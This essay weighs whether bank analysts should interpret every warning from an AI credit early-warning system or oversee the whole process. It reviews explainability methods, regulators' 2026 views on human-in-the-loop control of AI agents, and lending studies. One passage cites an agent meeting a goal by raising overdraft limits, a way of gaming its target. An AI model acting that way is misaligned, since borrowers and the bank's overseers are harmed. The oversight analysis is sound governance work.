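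The numbers also depend on what the software substitutes for the wholesaler's overdraft use when it calculates the risk from bad news alone, a choice that analysts seldom see. It can insert a standard figure, or average over firms that had similar news, which probably used more of their overdrafts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points to at least four versions of the Shapley value that differ in this substitution, and recommends that anyone who presents the values name the version. A bank that changes its software could therefore get a different explanation for the same score.

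Other methods have similar limits. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME, which alters a borrower's data slightly and fits a simpler model to the results, and counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the data that would alter the output. For the wholesaler, a counterfactual explanation might be that overdraft use below 80% would have produced no warning. But the firm could get below 80% by paying its suppliers late, which would remove the warning and leave the firm worse off. Small changes in the data can also lead to very different explanations, and there is no accepted test of whether an explanation is correct (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025).

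A bank can instead choose a model that is easier to understand. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe a test they ran with colleagues on loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. They forced an XGBoost model to follow common sense, so that a higher income could never raise the predicted risk. The model lost very little accuracy and relied on the same main factors, but it also pulled extreme scores towards the average, and some borrowers who later defaulted received lower risk scores than before. This would be a serious drawback in an early warning system, which depends on picking out the extreme cases. A clearer model would also still have the same inputs for both versions of the wholesaler.

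### Knowledge that is not in the file

Economists distinguish hard information, which a bank can verify and record as data, from soft information, which is hard to record and usually comes from dealing with the borrower. The wholesaler's overdraft balance is hard information. Soft information includes whether the owner answers questions openly, how she handled the last bad season and whether the buyer at the chain trusts her.

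*JevRisk* undermines another argument for human interpretation, that only a person can put a figure in context. Large cash deposits, for example, are normal for a restaurant owner and odd for a student, but a simple rule treats both alike. The paper's language model read each customer's profile together with the warning signs, and performed as well as or better than models trained on about a thousand labelled customers. In a money laundering test on synthetic bank data, its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.830 for counting the warning signs. Rating more than 300,000 loan applicants cost about $15.

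These were personal customers, but a similar system could surely learn that garden furniture wholesalers borrow more in January. The case for the analyst therefore has to rest on information not yet in the file. Once the relationship manager types "chain stopped ordering in November" into the system, a model can use it as well as a person can. But somebody first has to think of the question, persuade the owner to answer it and judge whether the answer is honest.

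A review in which the analyst only looks at the screen is therefore much harder to justify. A bank that wants to benefit from soft information has to give analysts time to make phone calls and perhaps visit the warehouse.

*How Artificial Intelligence reshapes the effects of relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) provides evidence from Italy that soft information changes what banks do. It compares banks that used AI in credit scoring with banks that did not, in the year before Covid-19 and the year after it began. At banks without AI, a lending relationship twice as long was associated with loan growth 0.45 percentage points lower in normal times and 0.91 points higher in the crisis. At banks with AI, loan growth was 0.75 points higher in normal times and 0.65 points higher in the crisis, and the change between the two periods was not significant.

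Bankers without AI may have used what they knew about long-standing customers to decide who deserved help. They may also have been lenient with familiar firms, or made up for giving them poor terms in earlier years. The study measured loan volumes and interest rates, so it cannot show whether anyone judged the borrowers correctly. Banks with AI were also free to collect soft information, and they offered long-standing customers better terms in normal times. The results are consistent with the view that relationships give bankers useful knowledge, but they are weak evidence for it.

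### When conditions change

A model learns from past borrowers, so it can go wrong when the economy stops resembling the past. Hindustan Times' *AI lending trap* describes the most dangerous credit model as one that keeps giving confident scores after conditions have changed, perhaps because of a cyclone or a poor monsoon. Defaults reveal the problem only after the lender has made a batch of loans, but growing disagreement between experienced underwriters and the model can reveal it sooner.

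Suppose shipping delays lead most importers to order stock two months early. Overdraft use rises at hundreds of healthy firms, and a model trained on earlier winters flags them all. Analysts who call the first dozen firms hear the same explanation and can report it to the developers within a week.

Analysts' experience also comes from the past, and in the first months of Covid-19 nobody had much that was relevant. But an analyst can ask a firm what has changed, while a model can't reflect the change until there is enough new data. Prenio and Yong also want a human expert to check whether the patterns a model finds still make sense as the underlying data change. For the importers, though, a dozen calls would be enough to learn what had changed. A general change in conditions is therefore a good reason to interpret some warnings, but a weaker reason to interpret all of them. A change that affects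 only one firm is a stronger reason to interpret every warning, because the bank will miss it unless someone looks at that firm.

### Giving reasons and answering for them

A bank that cuts the wholesaler's limit should be able to say why, whatever the law requires. If the bank tells the owner that she appears to have lost her largest customer, she can produce a signed order and show that the bank is mistaken. Telling her only that the firm's predicted risk rose by eight points gives her no specific claim to dispute. Prenio and Yong cite principles from Singapore's financial regulator under which customers should be able to ask about AI-driven decisions and appeal against them. Under these principles, the firm should consider any verified information the customer supplies when it reviews the decision.

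This argument covers only the warnings that lead to action against a borrower, and many lead to none.

Prenio and Yong accept that people make errors and have biases much as AI models do, but argue that people differ in that they "can be held unambiguously accountable". A supervisor can ask an analyst why she dismissed a warning and judge whether her reasons were good. The bank can retrain her or remove her from the job. None of this makes sense with a model, so responsibility has to pass to somebody who may never have looked at the borrower.

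Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) argues that the credit file should show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision. AI can organise the documents and find inconsistencies, but it cannot supply that understanding. An accurate summary that does not weigh one risk against another may be of little value to an examiner, or to a workout officer who reads the file after a default.

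But Prenio and Yong also point out that a reviewer who overrules a correct output may be liable for the error, which gives staff a reason to accept whatever the model produces. An analyst with little time and no power to change the loan could easily be blamed for a loss she had little chance of preventing. Accountability is a good argument for having an analyst interpret each warning only if she has the time and authority to reach her own view.

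Some supporters of explainable models have since softened their position. In *Managing explanations*, Prenio, Yong and their co-authors are open to letting banks use models that are harder to explain if they perform better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. This need not weaken the case for the analyst, because having someone who can explain the decision may matter more when nobody can fully explain the score.

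### Checking the analyst's story

Sceptics reply that analysts are good at inventing plausible stories. An analyst who sees 91% overdraft use at a garden furniture wholesaler in January will quickly think of spring stock, and may not look for other causes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people are more receptive to causal stories than to abstract statistics, and warn that misleading explanations can appear plausible. A SHAP chart could make this worse by giving the analyst an official-looking list of factors to build a story around.

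The best reply is that a bank can record an analyst's reason and check it later. "Seasonal" is too vague to be worth recording. A useful note gives the cause, the evidence and what should happen next: "The chain placed a larger spring order. I saw the signed order for €240,000 on 28 January. Overdraft use should be below 60% by the end of June." Colleagues can ask for the signed order the same day, and in July they can check the account to see whether the analyst was right.

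Under the international Basel rules, banks that use their own rating models must document human overrides of ratings and track their performance separately, as Prenio and Yong explain. Banks could do the same with dismissed warnings. In the earlier example, 160 of the 650 flagged firms really are deteriorating. If analysts dismissed 400 warnings at random, about 98 of those firms would go on to deteriorate. If only 30 of the 400 firms they actually dismissed did, the analysts would evidently be finding something that the score didn't capture.

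Recording analysts' reasons and forecasts takes time, and staff may learn to write notes that nobody can prove wrong. A firm can also recover for reasons the analyst did not consider, so a correct forecast does not prove that the analyst's explanation was right. But within a year or two, the bank will be able to see which analysts' forecasts are often wrong. If it does not record their reasons, it cannot tell a careful interpretation from a lucky guess.

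## The case for overseeing the process instead of each warning

A bank that checks its analysts' forecasts months later is already assessing the whole process as well as single warnings. Supporters of process oversight would put most of the human effort into that broader assessment. They argue that approving outputs one at a time is a weak control when there are many of them, and that the bank should instead make named people responsible for the whole process, from the data and the threshold to the action that follows a warning.

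Some failures can't be detected by reviewing warnings one at a time. Suppose that the bank in the earlier example, with 10,000 borrowers and 650 warnings a year, stops receiving data from a subsidiary where 800 of the borrowers keep their accounts. Those firms normally produce about one warning a week, so the weekly total falls from 12.5 to 11.5, which no analyst would notice. The remaining warnings can all be correct, and even the most careful reading of them wouldn't reveal the missing data. But someone who counts warnings by subsidiary would see none from this one in eight weeks, when about eight were expected. If the data were still arriving and warnings occurred independently, the chance of that would be e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000.

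Even if analysts interpreted all 650 warnings in the example perfectly, the bank would still miss the 40 deteriorating borrowers who never trigger one, unless a colleague happened to know about them. The people who choose the data, the model and the threshold have much more influence over how many borrowers the bank misses.

### What officials and bankers said in 2026

The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025 with British banks and insurers it supervises, and published a summary the following February. Participants said that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. They also doubted that banks could keep validating complex models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs.

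The Bank of England runs a consortium of people from finance, technology and universities with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' views, which are not official policy. Some members expected human-in-the-loop review to come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents. One argued that errors may become so hard to detect that firms will have to monitor a system's components in real time, as well as its outputs. In an early warning system, this could mean separately testing the software that matches news to borrowers, because an article linked to the wrong firm produces a warning that looks normal.

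In June, according to the next *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members observed that firms widely rely on a human in the loop even though this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, in which staff simulate bad outcomes and unexpected data. A credit team could simulate a month in which a town's largest employer closes, run the data through the system, and count how many warnings reach analysts and how many of those concern the employer's suppliers.

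In May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board warned that human checks on individual outputs are inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They said firms must assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before generative AI.

In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes (Breeden, 2026). She added that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

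None of these people was talking about credit monitoring. Breeden's examples were agents that trade in financial markets and agents that shop and pay for consumers, where a person may have no time to approve each step. The parts manufacturer declined over a year, so the argument from speed hardly applies to it, but the arguments from volume and hidden errors do apply to early warning. The roundtable participants worked for firms that would save money if supervisors accepted less manual review, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond their opinions.

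### Sound Practice 10

The most detailed official text on the question is Sound Practice 10, the human oversight section of the Financial Stability Board's June draft guidance. Under it, oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. For a credit analyst, ability would include seeing the evidence and knowing where the model tends to fail. Authority would mean she can stop a proposed cut in a credit limit. Her incentive depends on whether her manager rewards good decisions or just keeping the queue short, and the Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight.

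The draft also calls for firms to track when people override the system, look for patterns and use them to improve both the model and the reviews. For generative AI and agents, it also calls for firms to investigate reviewers who always approve the system's recommendations, and cases where overrides are so common that the system itself seems to be at fault.

In early warning, constant dismissal is at least as suspicious as constant approval. At the higher threshold in the example, only a quarter of warnings are correct. If an analyst confirmed 100 in a row, it would be obvious that she wasn't reading them. If she dismissed every warning unread, she would be right three times out of four, and her record would look respectable until borrowers defaulted.

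Sound Practice 10 lists six forms of oversight, which include both reading each output and overseeing the process, but for agents the draft leans towards high-level control. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them, so the Board expects that other AI systems will sometimes have to help with the monitoring.

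Industry groups wanted the Board to go further. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked it to avoid any suggestion that every use of AI needs human oversight. For lower-risk uses, the association preferred automated controls, comparison with other models and independent testing to manual reviews that add nothing. It also wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice rather than by whether a review step formally exists. This is a fair test, but it applies equally to automated monitoring, which also fails if nobody looks at the dashboard.

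*Response to Consultation*, from the Institute of International Finance (IIF), another industry association, proposed renaming the practice "human accountability and effective oversight" because the word "human" might otherwise lead firms to assign people to low-value checking. The IIF added that AI may prove better than people at oversight when meaningful events are infrequent. Watching for a failed data feed is that kind of work. In the IIF's survey for the first half of 2026, 81% of financial firms used AI to automate or support the governance of AI models, though this figure does not measure how well the practice works.

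The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), which represent banks operating in the United States, reported that AI agents overseeing other agents had been more accurate than people in certain contexts, but did not name the contexts or give figures. They also wrote that banks set higher standards of explanation for credit-related systems than for low-risk productivity tools, so a bank would struggle to present its early warning system as a minor use of AI.

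The Financial Stability Board's final guidance of 15 October kept human oversight in proportion to risk. How much oversight a system needs also depends on how explainable it is, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). But the Board became stricter about higher-risk uses and now calls more intensive human oversight critical for them, CNA reported.

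The Board also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase that GFMA had opposed. It now tells firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of overdrafts close to their limit could do so by raising the limits. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. A bank would therefore have to keep checking whether an agent still behaved as it did when it was approved.

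### Letting the system handle small, reversible actions

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* describes how a bank might divide work between AI agents and people. The bank sets boundaries at which an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or hand over to a person. These boundaries depend on an action's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, how sensitive it is and whom it affects outside the bank. Some actions are forbidden, and some need one or two human approvals. JPMorgan still considers a human in the loop an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions.

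A stronger version of process oversight applies this to early warning by automating small, reversible actions and sending analysts only the large or unusual cases. With a dividing line at €50,000 of debt, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Borrower owes less than €50,000 | Borrower owes €50,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Send a standard letter or ask for recent accounts | System acts alone | System acts alone and informs the relationship manager |
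| Close a warning without action | System acts alone; analysts re-examine a sample | Analyst decides |
| Add the borrower to the watchlist | System acts alone; an analyst can reverse it | Analyst decides |
| Cut the credit limit or demand collateral | Analyst decides | Credit committee decides |

A person needs to review any cut to a credit limit, even for the smallest borrower. The bank could restore the old limit in a minute, but that would not undo the damage if the firm's wage payments had already bounced. The bank therefore has to judge reversibility by the effect on the borrower.

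The rules also need to limit the total effect of the system's actions. The Board's draft suggests human approval for agents' transactions above a set value, but a faulty rule could affect hundreds of small borrowers in one night without any single transaction reaching that value. If each borrower owed €20,000, 400 of them would owe €8 million. A bank could require approval once the system has acted on, say, 20 borrowers in a day.

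Suppose that 400 of the 650 warnings concern borrowers below the line, and that analysts re-examine a random 10% of those. At 45 minutes each, the 40 reviews take 30 hours. That leaves 458 of the original 488 hours for the 250 larger cases, or about 110 minutes each instead of 45. The analyst would have time to call the owner of the garden furniture wholesaler, which has a €300,000 overdraft limit, and check the orders from the chain. This extra time is the most attractive feature of the design, because it gives the supporters of interpretation what they want for the borrowers who could cost the bank most.

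Saving money on analysts is a less convincing reason. A review pays for itself when the borrower's debt is above a certain size:

break-even debt = cost of a review ÷ (precision × share of the debt that the review saves)

The last term is the average share of a deteriorating borrower's debt that human review saves beyond what the automatic response would have saved. A 45-minute review costs €60 at €80 an hour, and precision is about 25%. If the review saves 2% of the debt, the break-even debt is €12,000. If it saves 0.5%, the break-even is €48,000. A bank should therefore have evidence that human review achieves very little for small borrowers before it sets the threshold at €50,000. If analysts have no spare hours, the threshold can reasonably be higher, because reviewing a small borrower then takes time away from a large one.

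### Owners, samples and stop conditions

The quality of process oversight depends on the people who do it. On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority published examples of its findings at British firms. Some had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

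An early warning system therefore needs named owners from the start, and the Financial Stability Board suggests keeping a matrix of who is responsible at each stage. Each owner could also have a condition that stops automatic action. The figures here are illustrations:

| Owner | Responsible for | Automatic action stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | The threshold and the limits on what the system may do alone | Weekly warnings reach twice their normal number |
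| Head of credit data | Complete and recent data | A group of accounts sends no data for three days |
| Head of modelling | The model's accuracy | Fewer than 70% of new defaults had an earlier warning |
| Head of credit analysis | The quality of reviews and samples | More than 5% of sampled cases prove wrong |

The Board prefers firms to set such limits before they see the results. Otherwise, a manager who learns that the system warned of only 60% of defaults may then decide that 60% is acceptable.

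Members of the Bank of England's consortium proposed four steps for handling a failure: identify its type, find the signals that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance. For the subsidiary's missing data, the signal is eight weeks without a warning, and the evidence is the date of the last payment record. The control might be to stop closing warnings automatically and put the 800 firms on manual review until the data returns.

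Stopping the whole system could do more harm than the fault itself. Consortium members worried that a kill switch might interrupt payments across the financial system, and a bank that switched off its early warning system would be monitoring none of its 10,000 borrowers. Stopping the automatic actions but keeping the warnings would be safer. JPMorgan similarly recommends that an agent that runs into problems be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand over to a person. But the Institute of International Finance points out that firms do not keep enough staff in reserve to do the work of high-volume automation by hand. The bank would need to decide in advance which reviews could wait if analysts suddenly had to read the 400 smaller cases as well.

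Sampling is the main way to find out whether the system closes warnings that it should have passed to a person. A second analyst also needs to re-examine a random selection of the warnings that analysts dismiss. Sampling finds common faults easily but can miss rare ones. If the system mishandles 40 of the 400 smaller cases, a random sample of 40 will contain about four of them and has a 99% chance of containing at least one. If the system mishandles only four, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

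### When only one case is wrong

The obvious objection is that a single wrong case can go unnoticed. Take a hypothetical café with an overdraft limit of €15,000. Its card takings fall in March, and the system raises a warning. In April the owner pays in €8,000 of her own savings, the score improves, and the system closes the warning. The café shuts in July with its overdraft fully drawn. An analyst who had looked at the account would have seen that the money came from the owner and not from customers, but the review sample had only a 10% chance of including the café.

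Supporters of process oversight can reply that people who read every warning may also miss the problem. A hurried analyst might also have taken the €8,000 for a recovery in sales. A fair comparison is between the errors the bank makes when it reads every warning and those it makes when it reads only some of them, but more carefully. The limit on automatic decisions also caps the bank's loss on the café at €15,000, plus interest and fees.

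They can add that a bank can use one failure to protect many other borrowers. After the café closes, the head of modelling can search for other firms whose owners are depositing their own savings, and change the software so that it no longer counts these deposits as income. An analyst who spotted the transfer would have helped only that café unless she reported what she found.

For this to work, the bank must be able to find out how it reached a particular decision. AEPROSER's *Response to Consultation*, from a Spanish association of outsourcing firms, distinguishes explaining a model from reconstructing a decision, which requires connecting the data, the model, the output, any human intervention and the person accountable. The association asked the Board to add a case study of a disputed credit or risk classification decision. An owner who challenges the bank's treatment of her café, or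 a court that hears the dispute, will want to know how the bank reached that decision, which the system's average error rate cannot show.

The reply is weaker on harm to borrowers. The €50,000 threshold is based on what the bank could lose, but when the bank takes a small loss, the owner may lose her entire business. If someone had called the café owner in March, she might have closed the café with her savings intact. The bank can forbid harmful automatic actions, but this does not help a borrower who needed a call and didn't get one.

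### Where the two positions disagree

Both sides would have an analyst investigate the wholesaler and a person decide on any cut in a credit limit. They also agree that people remain accountable and that the bank should check how often its reviewers are wrong. They disagree about a warning on a small borrower whose case looks ordinary. Supporters of interpretation think somebody should ask what is happening at the firm before the bank closes the warning or acts on it. Supporters of process oversight would let the system handle the warning without anyone reading it, provided samples and later defaults show that this costs the bank less than having someone read it.

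Promising that analysts will still see unusual cases is not enough, because software picks out those cases. If the wholesaler had an overdraft limit of €30,000 instead of €300,000, the software still could not tell a larger order from a lost customer. The bank could use past results to estimate how many such firms had lost a customer, but it would not know whether this one had.

How much that matters depends partly on how often knowing the cause would change the bank's response, and on how much money the better response would save, which is the uncertain term in the break-even formula. The case for reading warnings on €30,000 loans is strong if reviews of small borrowers save 2% of the debt, but it fails if they save 0.5%.

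The rest of the disagreement is about what a bank owes a borrower. A low error rate will not persuade someone who believes a bank should review a firm individually before treating it as a risk. This objection applies most clearly to the watchlist in the design above, where the system can add a small firm without anyone reading the warning. The owner will probably never learn of it, and so cannot ask the bank to look again.

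## Does human judgement improve on the model's credit predictions?

The case for having analysts read every warning is much weaker if analysts who see the model's output predict no better than the model alone. A bank that already runs an early warning system therefore needs to know whether the model plus a reviewer predicts better than the model alone. Many studies instead compare people's predictions with a model's, or compare people who have a model's help with people who don't.

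Whether human judgement appears to improve on a model's predictions can depend on the comparison. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with participants ranging from doctors to students. They measured results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

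Across all the experiments, adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better alone (g = −0.54) and raised it where the person was better (g = 0.46). In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When people in the same experiment classified pictures of birds, they scored 81%, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

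These experiments are dated because AI models have improved a great deal since 2023. AI probably now outperforms people on more tasks, so adding a person may worsen results more often. In over 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an analyst who approves each warning. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was small and could easily be due to chance, so they offer little support for dividing the work that way.

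### People and a machine deciding separately

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced an automated underwriting system and randomly assigned each loan application to the machine or a human underwriter. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) followed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than the human underwriters' loans. Part of the extra profit came from the machine's interest rates, which were 0.44 percentage points higher.

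Some of the gap came from incentives. The lender required a higher rate and a special exception for risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters, who were competing with other lenders for the business, favoured risky borrowers just below 125% and gave them cheap loans. After three years, the machine's loans just below 125% had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

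The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. This counts against automating the ordinary cases and giving people the difficult ones. But the trial counted a loan as complex if its default was hard to predict from figures such as the credit score and the borrower's debts, whereas the garden furniture wholesaler is difficult because nobody at the bank knows whether it still has its largest customer.

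Nobody in the trial could correct the model, so the trial does not measure what a reviewer would have added. An underwriter who performs worse than the model over a million decisions may still be right in a few hundred cases where the model is badly wrong.

### What people know and the model does not

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, directly tested combining human judgement with a model's predictions. They worked with Credit2B, an American company that gives suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each business customer. A neural network predicted which customers would pay late. The experiment covered 428 suppliers, which had nearly 500,000 customers between them. In December 2018, half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect what they knew.

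Late payment fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Their customers' credit scores also rose by two to three points more, on a scale of 0 to 100. The suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, which suggests that they were better at recognising undervalued customers than at spotting hidden trouble, the skill an early warning analyst mostly needs.

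The gain from human judgement came almost entirely from private firms without social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private firms with a social media presence, suppliers who relied on the model did just as well. Current models use far more data than one from 2018, so there may now be fewer borrowers about whom a person knows something the model doesn't capture.

The slider made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Orders also grew 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for those without it, so some suppliers may have accepted the risk to win sales. A bank that measured only defaults would count that as poor judgement, although a sales department might consider the extra orders worth the risk.

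The 13% warrants caution. Even before the experiment, the average supplier's lending differed from the model's recommendation by 62%, so Costello and her colleagues were comparing groups with more and less discretion, none of which followed the model alone. They tracked payments for only two months and had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would examine. Still, random assignment makes this better evidence than most on whether private information helps.

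Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) similarly found, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but having contextual information did. The equivalent for a credit analyst would be information from a call to the borrower.

### Correcting the model with the same information

People can sometimes improve on a model without knowing anything extra. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information loan evaluators saw about each applicant and whether they saw the reasons for the AI's recommendation. Evaluators saw either 12 items, such as income and home ownership, or about 70, including shopping habits, phone use and spending on online games.

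The default rates, given in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), differed widely:

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it used AI | 12.8% |
| People with the larger set of information | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set | 5.2% |
| People with the larger set, the AI's recommendation and its reasons | 3.1% |

Per 1,000 loans, people and the AI together had 31 defaults, while the AI alone had 52. This is an exception to the pattern in the pooled experiments, because people improved on the AI even though it was far better than people alone. They did so only when they had both the larger set of information and the AI's reasons. Evaluators who had both also reduced the AI's bias towards men, which came from its heavy reliance on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness.

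Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, examined the same four combinations of information and reasons, probably in the same experiment, so their paper should not count as separate confirmation. They also traced the source of the gain, finding that evaluators did best when they overruled the algorithm because it seemed to contradict itself. For example, an early warning system might give falling income as the main reason for a warning when the account shows income rising.

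Tian Lu, who worked on both papers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that fairly few corrections produced the improvement, and that decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the AI too often. Seeing the AI's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made them better at choosing when. Lu says the main benefit was fewer rejections of good borrowers. If the two papers describe the same experiment, evaluators must also have turned down some bad borrowers, because cutting the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% only by adding good ones would have required the company to increase its lending by about two thirds.

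*Second Opinions* (2026), a more recent study of loan pricing, supports the same conclusion. It compares borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles after an AI had set their interest rates. Rates were significantly higher on loans that a person also reviewed, and the size of the reviewer's change helped predict default beyond the AI's prediction. The reviewers had the same information as the AI but seem to have interpreted it differently. Part of the increase may have been caution, which would lose the bank some good customers.

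A model can also misjudge many borrowers at once when conditions change. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied about 180,000 American car loans made by the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen between 2018 and 2022. At certain credit scores these lenders became more likely to use automated underwriting, so Khoei could compare similar borrowers just above and just below each cut-off. Before the pandemic, loans approved by machines performed like those approved by people. Afterwards, the automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

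Those estimates look too large. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cut-off raised the chance of automated underwriting by about 8 percentage points, so the method scales up a small difference in defaults to estimate what full automation would do. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because Khoei also found that lenders who automated all their underwriting did worse in the pandemic than lenders who used both automated and human underwriting. Human underwriters seem to have reacted by making smaller and shorter loans.

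In Italy, bankers without AI supported familiar customers through the same crisis. Gambacorta and colleagues estimated that a firm at the 75th percentile for length of relationship with its main bank gained about 5% more total term lending in the crisis than one at the 25th. The difference was only about 2% if the main bank used AI and supplied half the firm's credit. The American underwriters became stricter and the Italian bankers more generous. Both groups may have been right about their own borrowers, but only Khoei measured defaults.

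### Adjustments that follow a pattern or add noise

Some human adjustments are so regular that a program can predict them. At a large American commercial bank, a scorecard gave each business borrower a risk rating from 1 (safest) to 15, and a manager then set the final rating. In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) examined 37,449 ratings of 4,414 borrowers between 2010 and 2018. Managers often changed the scorecard's rating. When it was 9, the most common rating, they kept it 7,671 times and moved it by one or two grades 4,437 times, usually towards higher risk.

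A random forest given the scorecard rating and the bank's other records correctly predicted the manager's final rating almost 96% of the time. Some of those records were human judgements, such as a grade for how well the borrower's management had handled a downturn. But the judgements and basic facts such as the borrower's industry together added only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy to a model that already had the scorecard rating and the financial figures. Most of the manager's apparent intuition therefore followed patterns in the numbers.

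The 96% may overstate the algorithm's performance. The average borrower had more than eight ratings in the data, and unless the test kept all of each borrower's ratings in either the training set or the test set, part of that performance could come from training on the same firms.

A predictable adjustment can still be a good one. If managers are right to mark down a certain industry, the bank can add that rule to the scorecard so that managers don't have to apply it themselves. Harding and Vasconcelos did not test whether the managers were right, partly because the data contained only 359 defaults. Managers' private knowledge would show up in the 4% of ratings that the algorithm got wrong, about 1,500 of them, but so would their random errors.

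Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, estimated the monetary value of human changes to an AI's decisions. They studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that let an AI make every decision from 2021 to mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI rejected so many applicants that the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. Before deciding, the officer reads the AI's report and talks to the applicant for about half an hour. The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and uses language models for some of its analysis, so it is closer to current systems than the car lender's machine or Credit2B's network.

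On 18,490 loans approved in 2024, the officers lent more than the AI recommended, at lower rates and for longer. Their changes reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero and 52% of the changes raised profit, but a minority of expensive mistakes pulled the average down. Even after Chen and her co-authors capped the extreme values, the worst changes cost 27% of the loan, while the best gained 11%.

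The comparison is probably a little unfair to the officers. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans, but the main calculation still credits it with the profit it would have made on the terms it suggested. The company brought in the officers to find good borrowers among the AI's rejections, but the method measures how well they did this less accurately than it measures the effect of their changes to loan terms. The method also leaves out every applicant the officers turned down.

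### From granting loans to monitoring them

Most of this evidence concerns new loans, and defaults are much rarer among a bank's existing business borrowers. The figures from the car loan trial imply that nearly a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted. In Germain and Vrins' data on corporate clients, a default followed only 3.27% of the monthly observations, and at the bank in Harding and Vasconcelos's study, a default followed under 1% of ratings. With so few defaults, it takes much longer to tell whether an analyst is skilled or lucky.

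Rare events also affect how much an analyst needs to know before overruling the model. At the higher threshold in the earlier example, 160 of the 650 firms with a warning are deteriorating, and so are 40 of the 9,350 without one. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of evidence needed to move a firm from one level of risk to another:

strength of evidence = odds after the evidence ÷ odds before it

An analyst would need a fact about 76 times as common among deteriorating firms as among healthy ones to raise the risk of a firm without a warning to that of the average firm with one, because the odds of deterioration would have to rise from 40 ÷ 9,310 to 160 ÷ 490. Lowering the risk of a firm with a warning from 25% to 5% takes a fact only about six times as common among healthy firms as among deteriorating ones. A signed order from the wholesaler's largest customer might well be enough. Analysts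 should therefore find it easier to clear healthy firms than to find the deteriorating ones the model missed, although wrongly dismissing a warning will usually cost the bank more than an unnecessary review.

An analyst can dismiss a warning without disagreeing with the model, so the finding that people should only occasionally overrule it needs careful interpretation here too. In the example, three quarters of the warnings concern healthy firms, so a good analyst would dismiss most of them. If the model gives each firm in a group a 25% chance of deteriorating and a quarter of them do, it was right about the group, and the analyst is working out which firms make up that quarter.

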